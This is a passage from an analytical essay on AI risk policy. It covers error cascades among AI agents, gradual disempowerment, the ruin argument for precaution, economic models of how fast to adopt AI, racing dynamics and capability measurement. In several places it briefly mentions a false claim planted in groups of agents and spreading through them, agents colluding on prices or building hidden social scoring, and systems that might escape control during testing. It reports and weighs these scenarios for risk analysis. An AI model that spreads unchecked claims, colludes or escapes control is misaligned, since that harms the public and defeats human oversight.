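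Financial data are more plentiful but harder to interpret. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied the branching model to 24 million price changes in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to estimate what share were reactions to earlier price changes rather than to outside news. This share equals m in the model, because each initial event leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) events, including itself, so a fraction 1 − m of all events are initial. They estimated that m rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007. The average number of price changes per piece of news therefore rose from about 1.4 to more than 3.3.

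*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) disputes the increase. It uses longer stretches of data and a different assumption about how slowly the influence of a price change fades, and finds that m stayed at 1, the critical value, throughout. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, treats how best to estimate m as an open question. The disagreement is large, since an m of 0.7 means 3.3 events per initial event, while at an m of 1 the number is no longer finite. Since m is still disputed for one of the best-recorded markets in the world, estimates for AI systems that have barely begun to interact deserve little confidence. Even an m near 1 doesn't mean that a market is about to collapse, because most price changes are harmless.

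### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how errors spread when AI agents work together and read one another's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold much like m = 1. Suppose that in each round, an agent that relies on a false claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β and drops it with probability δ. The agent relies on the claim for 1/δ rounds on average. If it has k readers, it passes the claim to about kβ/δ of them, and the error tends to spread if this number is greater than 1.

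For example, let β be 0.1 and δ be 0.4. In a group of four agents that all read one another, each has three readers, so the number is 0.75 and the error tends to die out. In a group of six agents of the same kind, each has five readers, so the number is 1.25 and the error tends to spread.

Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. The claim reached all agents when they communicated through a central hub, 98 percent when they communicated freely, 92 percent when they worked in layers, and 82 percent when the layers also had sideways links. Agents rarely dropped the claim after adopting it, and the fitted rate at which they did so (δ) ranged from 0 to 0.025 per round. A program that traced where each claim came from, and intervened when necessary, prevented the final spread in at least 89 percent of runs.

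*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, and found the opposite tendency. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some true statements along with the false ones. The score depends partly on another language model's judgment, which could be wrong.

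These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the unsupported claims in ordinary answers, many of which another model could recognise and correct. Xie and colleagues followed a single falsehood. A group of agents could make fewer mistakes on average and still agree on a specific error that none of them can check. The most important safeguard for a company that uses such groups is probably an agent that checks claims against a source outside the conversation.

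Errors can also spread along chains of agents without anyone planting them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises work by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of agents working together in seven popular frameworks and identified 14 ways the groups failed. Some failures came from poor checking, which let one agent's error through to the next. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better underlying models would not be enough to fix all 14. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same task and comparing their results, which will help only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

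There is much less evidence about larger networks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical electricity-trading agents that cause wild price swings by following one another's behavior, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In another scenario, agents in welfare services gradually create a hidden system of social scoring that nobody designed. Engineers can use such scenarios to decide what to look for, but the scenarios are not evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

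### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the idea of a cascade to society as a whole and contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human survival. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society over the years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

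Kasirzadeh divides such a process into four stages. It begins with a *perturbation*, such as a software bug in one AI model. In *propagation*, the bug disrupts other systems that depend on that model. *Amplification* occurs when those systems build on the faulty output, or when the effects return to the model and make its errors worse. In the last stage, *transition*, the system passes a tipping point and changes abruptly. In the branching model, accumulation is a slow rise in m. A single failure leads on average to two failures in total, counting itself, when m is 0.5, and to 100 when m is 0.99.

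Her main illustration is a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail. Governments can't coordinate a global response because they are struggling with crises and failing infrastructure at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

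Each step in the sequence is plausible enough, but the trigger is too large to test the hypothesis. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the story how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better illustration would start with an event the size of the Iberian blackout and show why a weakened society could not recover from it.

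Accumulation on a smaller scale is easier to study. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer might be sympathetic and acceptable by itself, but together the conversations could make other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate. They also warn against relying on averages, which can hide the people who are being harmed. Research has found that social media use is associated with better well-being in some adolescents and worse well-being in others.

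The accumulative hypothesis poses the same problem for a precautionary rule as a long series of small risks does. No single chatbot or trading program threatens civilisation, so none meets a harm condition that requires a possible catastrophe. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different remedies for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she favours central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when looking for threats to the whole banking system.

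### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could also lose control of its future without any collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labor and thinking to function. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy.

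If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, people will have less influence over both companies and governments. Firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that use AI instead. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less incentive to represent them. This can happen even before AI is that capable, because people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

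Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence voters and politicians. As with the two networks, an economy and a political system that each look stable alone may not be stable together. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people become richer but lose nearly all their say over what the economy produces, and a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them.

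*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants distort their users' values or understanding of the world, and the teams still outperform people who work alone, much important work could drift away from what people value while humans are still nominally doing it.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that these scenarios still depend on AI systems being misaligned, which means that they pursue aims people don't want. It considers the scenarios much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, and they seem to be right about competition. A firm with perfectly obedient AI will still replace its staff if its rivals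 do. But the owners of the AI would then hold the power, at least at first, and could still decide to share it. Their argument needs a further step to show why the owners would lose control too.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people throughout history have organised, protested and changed course in response to new technology. This is a good reason not to treat either account as a forecast, but it is less fair to Kulveit et al., who explain why opposition might fail. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers. But that explanation applies only late in the process. While most people still have jobs and votes, they have the power to resist, and Kulveit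 et al. don't show that they would wait too long to use it.

Opposition won't necessarily make the transition safer. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause serious social conflict before anyone has built it.

### From local failure to permanent catastrophe

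The basic branching model ignores repair, which can limit a cascade. If m is 0.9 and people fix half of all failures before they cause any others, m falls to 0.45 and the expected total number of failures falls from 10 to 1.8. The speed of a cascade therefore matters, because it determines how much time people have to make repairs. No human could have intervened during most of the 90-second Iberian cascade. Gradual disempowerment would take years, which would leave time for many corrections if people noticed the problem and agreed on what to do.

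Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its effects on economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can become a global one, but most economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, so it does little to support the claim that such a collapse would be irreversible.

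Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a local failure and a permanent catastrophe throughout their analysis. For one to lead to the other, the failure has to spread, people have to fail to contain it, the damage has to reach the scale of a civilisation, and recovery has to become impossible. Each step needs its own evidence. Even a worldwide disaster would strike people in very different places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that it would cause extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. A society's failure to recover by a particular date also doesn't prove that it never will.

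The probability of a catastrophe is different from the probability of a permanent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe would have a 5 percent chance of being permanent. The risk of a permanent catastrophe would then be 0.5 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that people permanently lose control without any such disaster, as in gradual disempowerment, the total is 1.5 percent. It would be a serious mistake to quote the 10 percent as the risk of extinction, or to count only the 0.5 percent and leave out gradual loss of control.

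The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the last one. Power grid records show that failures spread and that some cascades intensify, and the experiments with AI agents show that errors can spread among them too. None of this evidence comes from a society that failed to recover, so the case for a permanent catastrophe by accumulation rests on argument. However, we would also expect no precedent if such a catastrophe could happen only once.

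Showing that failures spread between connected systems is enough to justify some precautions. Hospitals that keep a manual way of scheduling operations, and regulators who discourage whole industries from relying on one AI model, would reduce the damage from ordinary outages even if no civilisation ever collapsed through such failures. A long ban on advanced AI would also need support for the later steps of the cascade argument, which lead from spreading failures to collapse, or a separate argument that AI could cause a decisive catastrophe.

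## When irreversible harm justifies going slower

Unlike most losses, *ruin* is permanent, so no later gain can make up for it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that ruin needs a stricter rule than other risks, because anyone who keeps risking ruin will eventually be ruined.

Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with $100 and bet everything they have every round. In each round, a gambler has a 99 percent chance of gaining 3 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The average return is about 2 percent a round, so the bet looks good. After 500 rounds, the gamblers' average wealth is about $1.7 million, but about seven of them hold all the money and the rest have nothing. A single gambler who has to keep playing can't receive that average, and has a 99 percent chance of ruin by then.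 Humanity is in the same position when it risks extinction.

The argument against taking a small risk of total ruin is strong if the risk will be taken indefinitely, but much weaker if it will be taken only once. Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. If each exposure carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, ruin becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 exposures, and the total risk from ten exposures is just 0.1 percent. Their best reply is that whatever reasoning permits the first exposure will also permit the next, which is the problem with judging AI releases one at a time.

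### Where the ruin argument applies

Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that is systemic, irreversible and *fat-tailed*. Systemic harm spreads from where it began through the whole system. In a fat-tailed distribution, one extreme event can outweigh all the others together. Wealth is fat-tailed, since one billionaire can own more than millions of poor people combined. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so body weight is thin-tailed. Past records are a good guide to thin-tailed harms such as heart attacks, but a calm record can mislead when tails are fat. For example, financial data from the 1980s onwards looked stable until the crash of 2008.

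On these grounds, they would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because scientists have studied its dangers for decades and most of the damage from an accident is local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants and spread irreversibly, and because farmers often grow a single variety over huge areas. The crop example shows how little evidence their rule requires, since they explain how an altered plant could spread everywhere but don't convincingly explain how it would then ruin the world's food supply.

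Restricting the precautionary principle to systemic harm answers the complaint that anyone who followed it could never cross a road. One pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's, so the principle doesn't cover it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about scientific models are a reason for more caution. Suppose engineers expect a flood 2 metres high, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and build a 4-metre wall. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the water will top the wall is about 1 in 30,000. If the standard deviation is really three quarters of a metre, the chance is about 1 in 260. The expected flood is the same, but the greater uncertainty makes disaster about 120 times as likely.

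The worst outcomes feared from AI, such as a permanent loss of control, would be systemic and irreversible. The evidence on cascades makes fat tails plausible too, though nobody has measured the tail. A scheduling program in one hospital doesn't pose this kind of risk. The ruin argument applies to the most capable models, and perhaps to those that many industries share, while ordinary risk management is enough for most AI products.

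### When every option carries some risk of ruin

The economist Lusk (2014), in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, endorses the objection that Taleb's argument is like an experiment without a control group, because what matters is how much riskier modified crops are than the alternatives. Lusk also replaces "doing damage" with "creating benefits" in the argument, which then implies that a great benefit with a small daily chance of occurring becomes nearly certain over time. In a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2015), one participant likewise suggested that the benefits might be infinite, or at least very large. Another pointed out that if every choice could lead to ruin, the precautionary principle would permit none of them.

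The last objection concerns a mathematical flaw in how Taleb and colleagues treat ruin. They count its harm as infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But a 1 percent chance of an infinite loss and a 50 percent chance of one have the same expected value, minus infinity, so someone choosing between them by expected value would have no reason to prefer the first.

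A sensible way to repair the precautionary principle is to choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. Suppose humanity has a 5 percent chance of extinction this century if it builds advanced AI and a 4 percent chance if it doesn't. Under this rule, humanity shouldn't build advanced AI, but it should if AI would prevent enough wars and pandemics to reverse the two figures.

Taleb and colleagues have grounds for treating inaction as safe in many cases. Life on Earth has survived natural variation for about three billion years, so the natural risk of ruin must be very low. But that record predates nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so it can't show that inaction is safe in a world that has them. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing the cause of a threat to countering it with a new intervention, which can introduce systemic risks of its own. This is a reason to be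 suspicious of plans to make the world safe by building a more powerful technology, but it doesn't prove that such plans always fail.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

A milder argument for delay doesn't assume infinite losses. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more before they have to make it. The extra value of waiting is called *option value*.

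Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer publish a model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The model has an 80 percent chance of being benign, in which case it brings benefits of 50 a year for two years. If it is dangerous, publishing it in either year causes a loss of 300. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 on average, and never publishing is worth 0, so an analyst who compared only those two options would publish.

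Now suppose scientists will discover within a year whether the model is dangerous. The government can wait for the result and then publish the model in the second year only if it is benign. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40, which is twice as much as publishing now, because the government gives up 40 in expected benefits during the first year but avoids an expected loss of 60.

The result depends on both learning and irreversibility. If nobody learns anything during the year, publishing at the end of it would lose 20 on average, so a government that waited would never publish and would end up with 0. With only a 40 percent chance of getting an answer, waiting is worth 16, which is less than publishing now. If officials could recall a dangerous model after a year and lose only 40, publishing now would be worth 72.

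Later work narrowed the case for waiting. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that expecting better information isn't always a reason to be more cautious now. People who can choose how much risk to take may reasonably take more today because they expect to correct any mistake later. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this to the precautionary principle. For one standard family of preferences, they found that the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if people's aversion to risk is below a certain level. Many estimates put it above that level, in which case the argument for caution has to come from irreversibility.

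### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economic models of AI differ on how fast to adopt it, partly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also cause great harm through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and abandoning the technology may be hard once a sector depends on it. In this model, the best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later.

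Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 30 percent chance of showing clear signs of it in any given year. If no signs appear, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 15 percent after one year and 4 percent after five. Sectors where misuse would do little damage can adopt it early, while sectors where misuse would do severe damage should wait.

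Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because there is then more to lose from adopting it too soon. Their results depend on the assumption that people can learn about the danger without using the technology widely.

Gans (2024), a different economist from Gan, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing that assumption. If people discover harms only through real use, delaying adoption postpones both the discovery and the benefits. The case for adopting faster is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. In the example of the published model, the government would learn nothing by waiting a year and would be better off publishing at once.

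A small trial might be better still. Suppose the developer can first give the model to 5 percent of users under controlled access, and the benefits and losses shrink in proportion. If the trial reveals whether the model is dangerous, it is worth 39 on average, almost as much as waiting for scientists to find out. But if a dangerous model does its full damage however few people use it, the trial is worth −18. Gans's argument is therefore convincing for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it gives little support to trying out a system that might escape human control during the trial.

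*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back, and it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. The regulator doesn't know everything the firm knows. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that goes slower than the cap keeps open the option of stopping if bad news comes, which also benefits the public.

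The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, so it is more credible than a long pause that a future government might end. But the proof assumes the regulator has enough information to work out the best pace, and AI developers have most of that information.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2024) models how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

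Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. An extra year of AI then brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent, so it is worth having. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to further consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since the gain then equals the loss. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to well-being, this takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

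The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also reduces deaths from disease, because people then trade one risk to their lives against another. Jones's model assumes that society survives once it switches the AI off, so it leaves out the possibility that stopping AI progress is itself dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing stays exposed to them. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and may bring protective inventions sooner. It also makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

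Suppose a society has to pass through four dangerous levels of technology before it reaches a safe one. At normal speed it spends ten years at each level, with a risk of 1 percent a year, and each step up adds a further 2 percent risk. The table assumes that the risk of each step rises in proportion to speed.

| Speed | Hazard from time spent | Hazard from steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.04 | 57% |
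| Normal | 0.40 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Double | 0.20 | 0.16 | 30% |
| Four times | 0.10 | 0.32 | 34% |

Going faster would always reduce the total risk if speed had no effect on the danger of each step, but if rushing makes the steps more dangerous, some intermediate speed is safest. In a passage that 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this but add that the safest speed is still above zero as long as the passage of time carries any risk.

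The most important assumption here is that safety comes with technology and wealth. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which protective technologies advance along with dangerous ones. But in a race to build more capable AI, safety research could fall behind. In Gan's model, an extra year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system by almost two thirds, so slowing down greatly reduces the total risk.

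The argument that faster growth is safer applies better to technology as a whole than to AI capability alone. It is also a stronger argument against a permanent halt than against a delay that researchers use to make AI safer. Guillouet and Martimort's tipping-point model gives another reason for early restraint, which is that the danger may jump without anyone noticing.

### Lives and income lost to delay

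Bostrom makes the strongest case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would raise their average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

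The 97 percent figure is the kind of misleading average that tempts the gamblers, because it gives full weight to centuries of extra life in the few cases where people survive and treats them as fair compensation for the many cases where everybody dies. Under Bostrom's more complicated models, which give less weight to very long lives, a high risk is still often acceptable. But all of the models include only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, a perspective Bostrom leaves for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

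Even Bostrom's approach often supports some delay. The 40 years of life expectancy can be modeled as a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death. If AI's risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, people alive today do best to wait about nine years, until it has fallen to 19 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 2 percent a year, they should launch at once. If research cuts it by 90 percent a year, they need to wait less than two years.

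These waiting times are sensitive to the assumed death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day means about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, and that rate extends the nine-year wait to about 20. If each death counts equally, a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points would save about 62 million lives in expectation, as many as superintelligence could save in that year.

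Bostrom suggests developing AI quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This is reasonable if the danger comes mainly from deployment, but much less so if a system could escape control while its developers are still building or testing it.

Delay also has an economic cost, though good planning may keep it modest. Gan compares policies under which a leading company puts extra computing power into safety research before resuming development. Under a cautious policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a shorter period of extra research keeps the danger within the same monthly limit and reduces the loss to about 4 percent. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast,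 but they suggest that the cost depends heavily on how the company uses its computers during the delay.

### Rivals who don't slow down

A developer that slows down may give up its lead without making anyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. When they race, as in Gan's 18-month scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the shared rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the risk is 4 percent. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only partway and most of the benefit is lost.

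In this model, a voluntary accord to audit safety without limiting speed, like the one six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race. Sharing all discoveries immediately would slow it, because no company could get ahead, but it would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals.

Companies can sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. If their systems get ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the firms hold back. In between, each may race or hold back depending on what it expects the other to do.

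For example, suppose both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster if they race than if they keep pace with safety. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant, they are better off holding back together only once that risk exceeds 10 percent. This threshold is far higher than the public would accept because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

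Experiments with people suggest that the firm in second place may be a greater problem than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A slowdown by the leader might reduce that pressure by letting others catch up, or it might make the race closer.

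A country with a lead in AI has some room for restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader. If both countries agree to pause, each needs time to respond to cheating by the other. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends that period to almost 32 months.

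Countries could still agree to slow down out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that they might choose a moratorium on superintelligence because losing control of it would harm the winner of the race as well. A country with a comfortable lead can pause more safely than one that is behind. Anthropic, which develops some of the leading models, argued in May 2026 that the United States should protect its lead in computing power, partly because this would make it easier to engage China on safety.

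The race with China is a much better argument against a unilateral halt than against modest safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear whether they would help or hurt. If the leader is six months ahead, a few weeks of testing could hardly decide the race, but a pause of several years could.

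### The innovation principle

Since 2013, a group of European companies critical of precaution has promoted a rival *innovation principle*, under which EU institutions should fully assess and address how any proposed law would affect innovation. The OECD treats the tension between the two principles as partly resolvable. Some opponents of the innovation principle suspect that the companies mainly want to weaken environmental and safety rules.

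*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow the development and use of AI, and that concrete benefits should take priority over speculative worries. This argument has some force when the feared harm is small or reversible, because companies and regulators can fix problems as they appear. They can't do that after an irreversible catastrophe, so ITIF's approach is least suited to the cases where the argument for precaution is strongest.

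Kaivanto argues that the weak innovation principle and the weak precautionary principle are compatible, because both fit his comparison of the losses from wrongly stopping a safe technology and wrongly allowing a dangerous one. The first requires officials to include the benefits people would lose, and the second requires them not to wait for certainty about the harms. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes support precaution on AI.

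The strong forms remain incompatible because, under each, one kind of loss is too important to trade against the other. Anyone who thinks no benefit could justify any risk of extinction will reject Kaivanto's comparison, and so will anyone who thinks a speculative danger should never hold back a real benefit.

Even people who accept the comparison may be unable to make it for a general-purpose model. Kaivanto thinks supervised trials can work for particular applications of such models but not for the models themselves. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays on a few hundred patients and estimate both kinds of error fairly well. The underlying model may also write software, give legal advice and help design proteins, and no trial of limited size could cover everything people might do with it.

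## How the risks of advanced AI are estimated, and how far to trust the numbers

Researchers have to combine several methods to estimate what could go wrong with advanced AI, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Tests measure what an AI system can do, risk models trace how that ability could lead to harm, and experts estimate what nobody has measured. The results range from fairly good measurements of performance on software tasks to guesses about human extinction that differ a hundredfold.

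### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks. To find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, evaluators may give it 40 programs with known flaws and count how many it can break into. Other people can repeat the test, but the score covers only those tasks, and the model may do better with improved tools or more attempts.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, converts such results into a *time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours.

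By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, evaluators can't tell how much harder the tasks could get before it failed.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, so comparing them with people no longer shows much about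 their limits.

People still do better than models on tasks that require judgment, but evaluators can't score these tasks automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these depend partly on the opinions of the people who grade the work.

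METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would turn a time horizon of 27 hours into about 12 or 62 hours.

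How much harder a task becomes for AI when it takes humans ten times as long depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

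Models also do less well in everyday work than these tests suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing some kinds of software. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on tests badly overstate what AI can do in practice. This criticism is fair for predictions about office work but weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked and can try again, much as in a test.

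Some of the most important measurements require access that only the developer can give. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

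### From capability to harm

A capable AI model isn't necessarily dangerous. If criminals already have more stolen passwords than they can use, an AI model that steals passwords adds little risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as an input to a risk model. The risk model consists of scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to harm, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each scenario is.

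Analysts can build a scenario forwards or backwards. An *event tree* works forwards from an event, such as the release of a model that can write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that criminals adapt the model for attacks, a 20 percent chance that existing defenses then miss the attack, and a 5 percent chance that an undetected attack disables a power grid. The chance of a blackout by this route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent.

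A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a disinformation campaign might change an election result only if its fake videos are convincing and the people checking for fakes miss them. Preventing either would block that route, so the tree helps analysts decide where a safeguard would be most useful.

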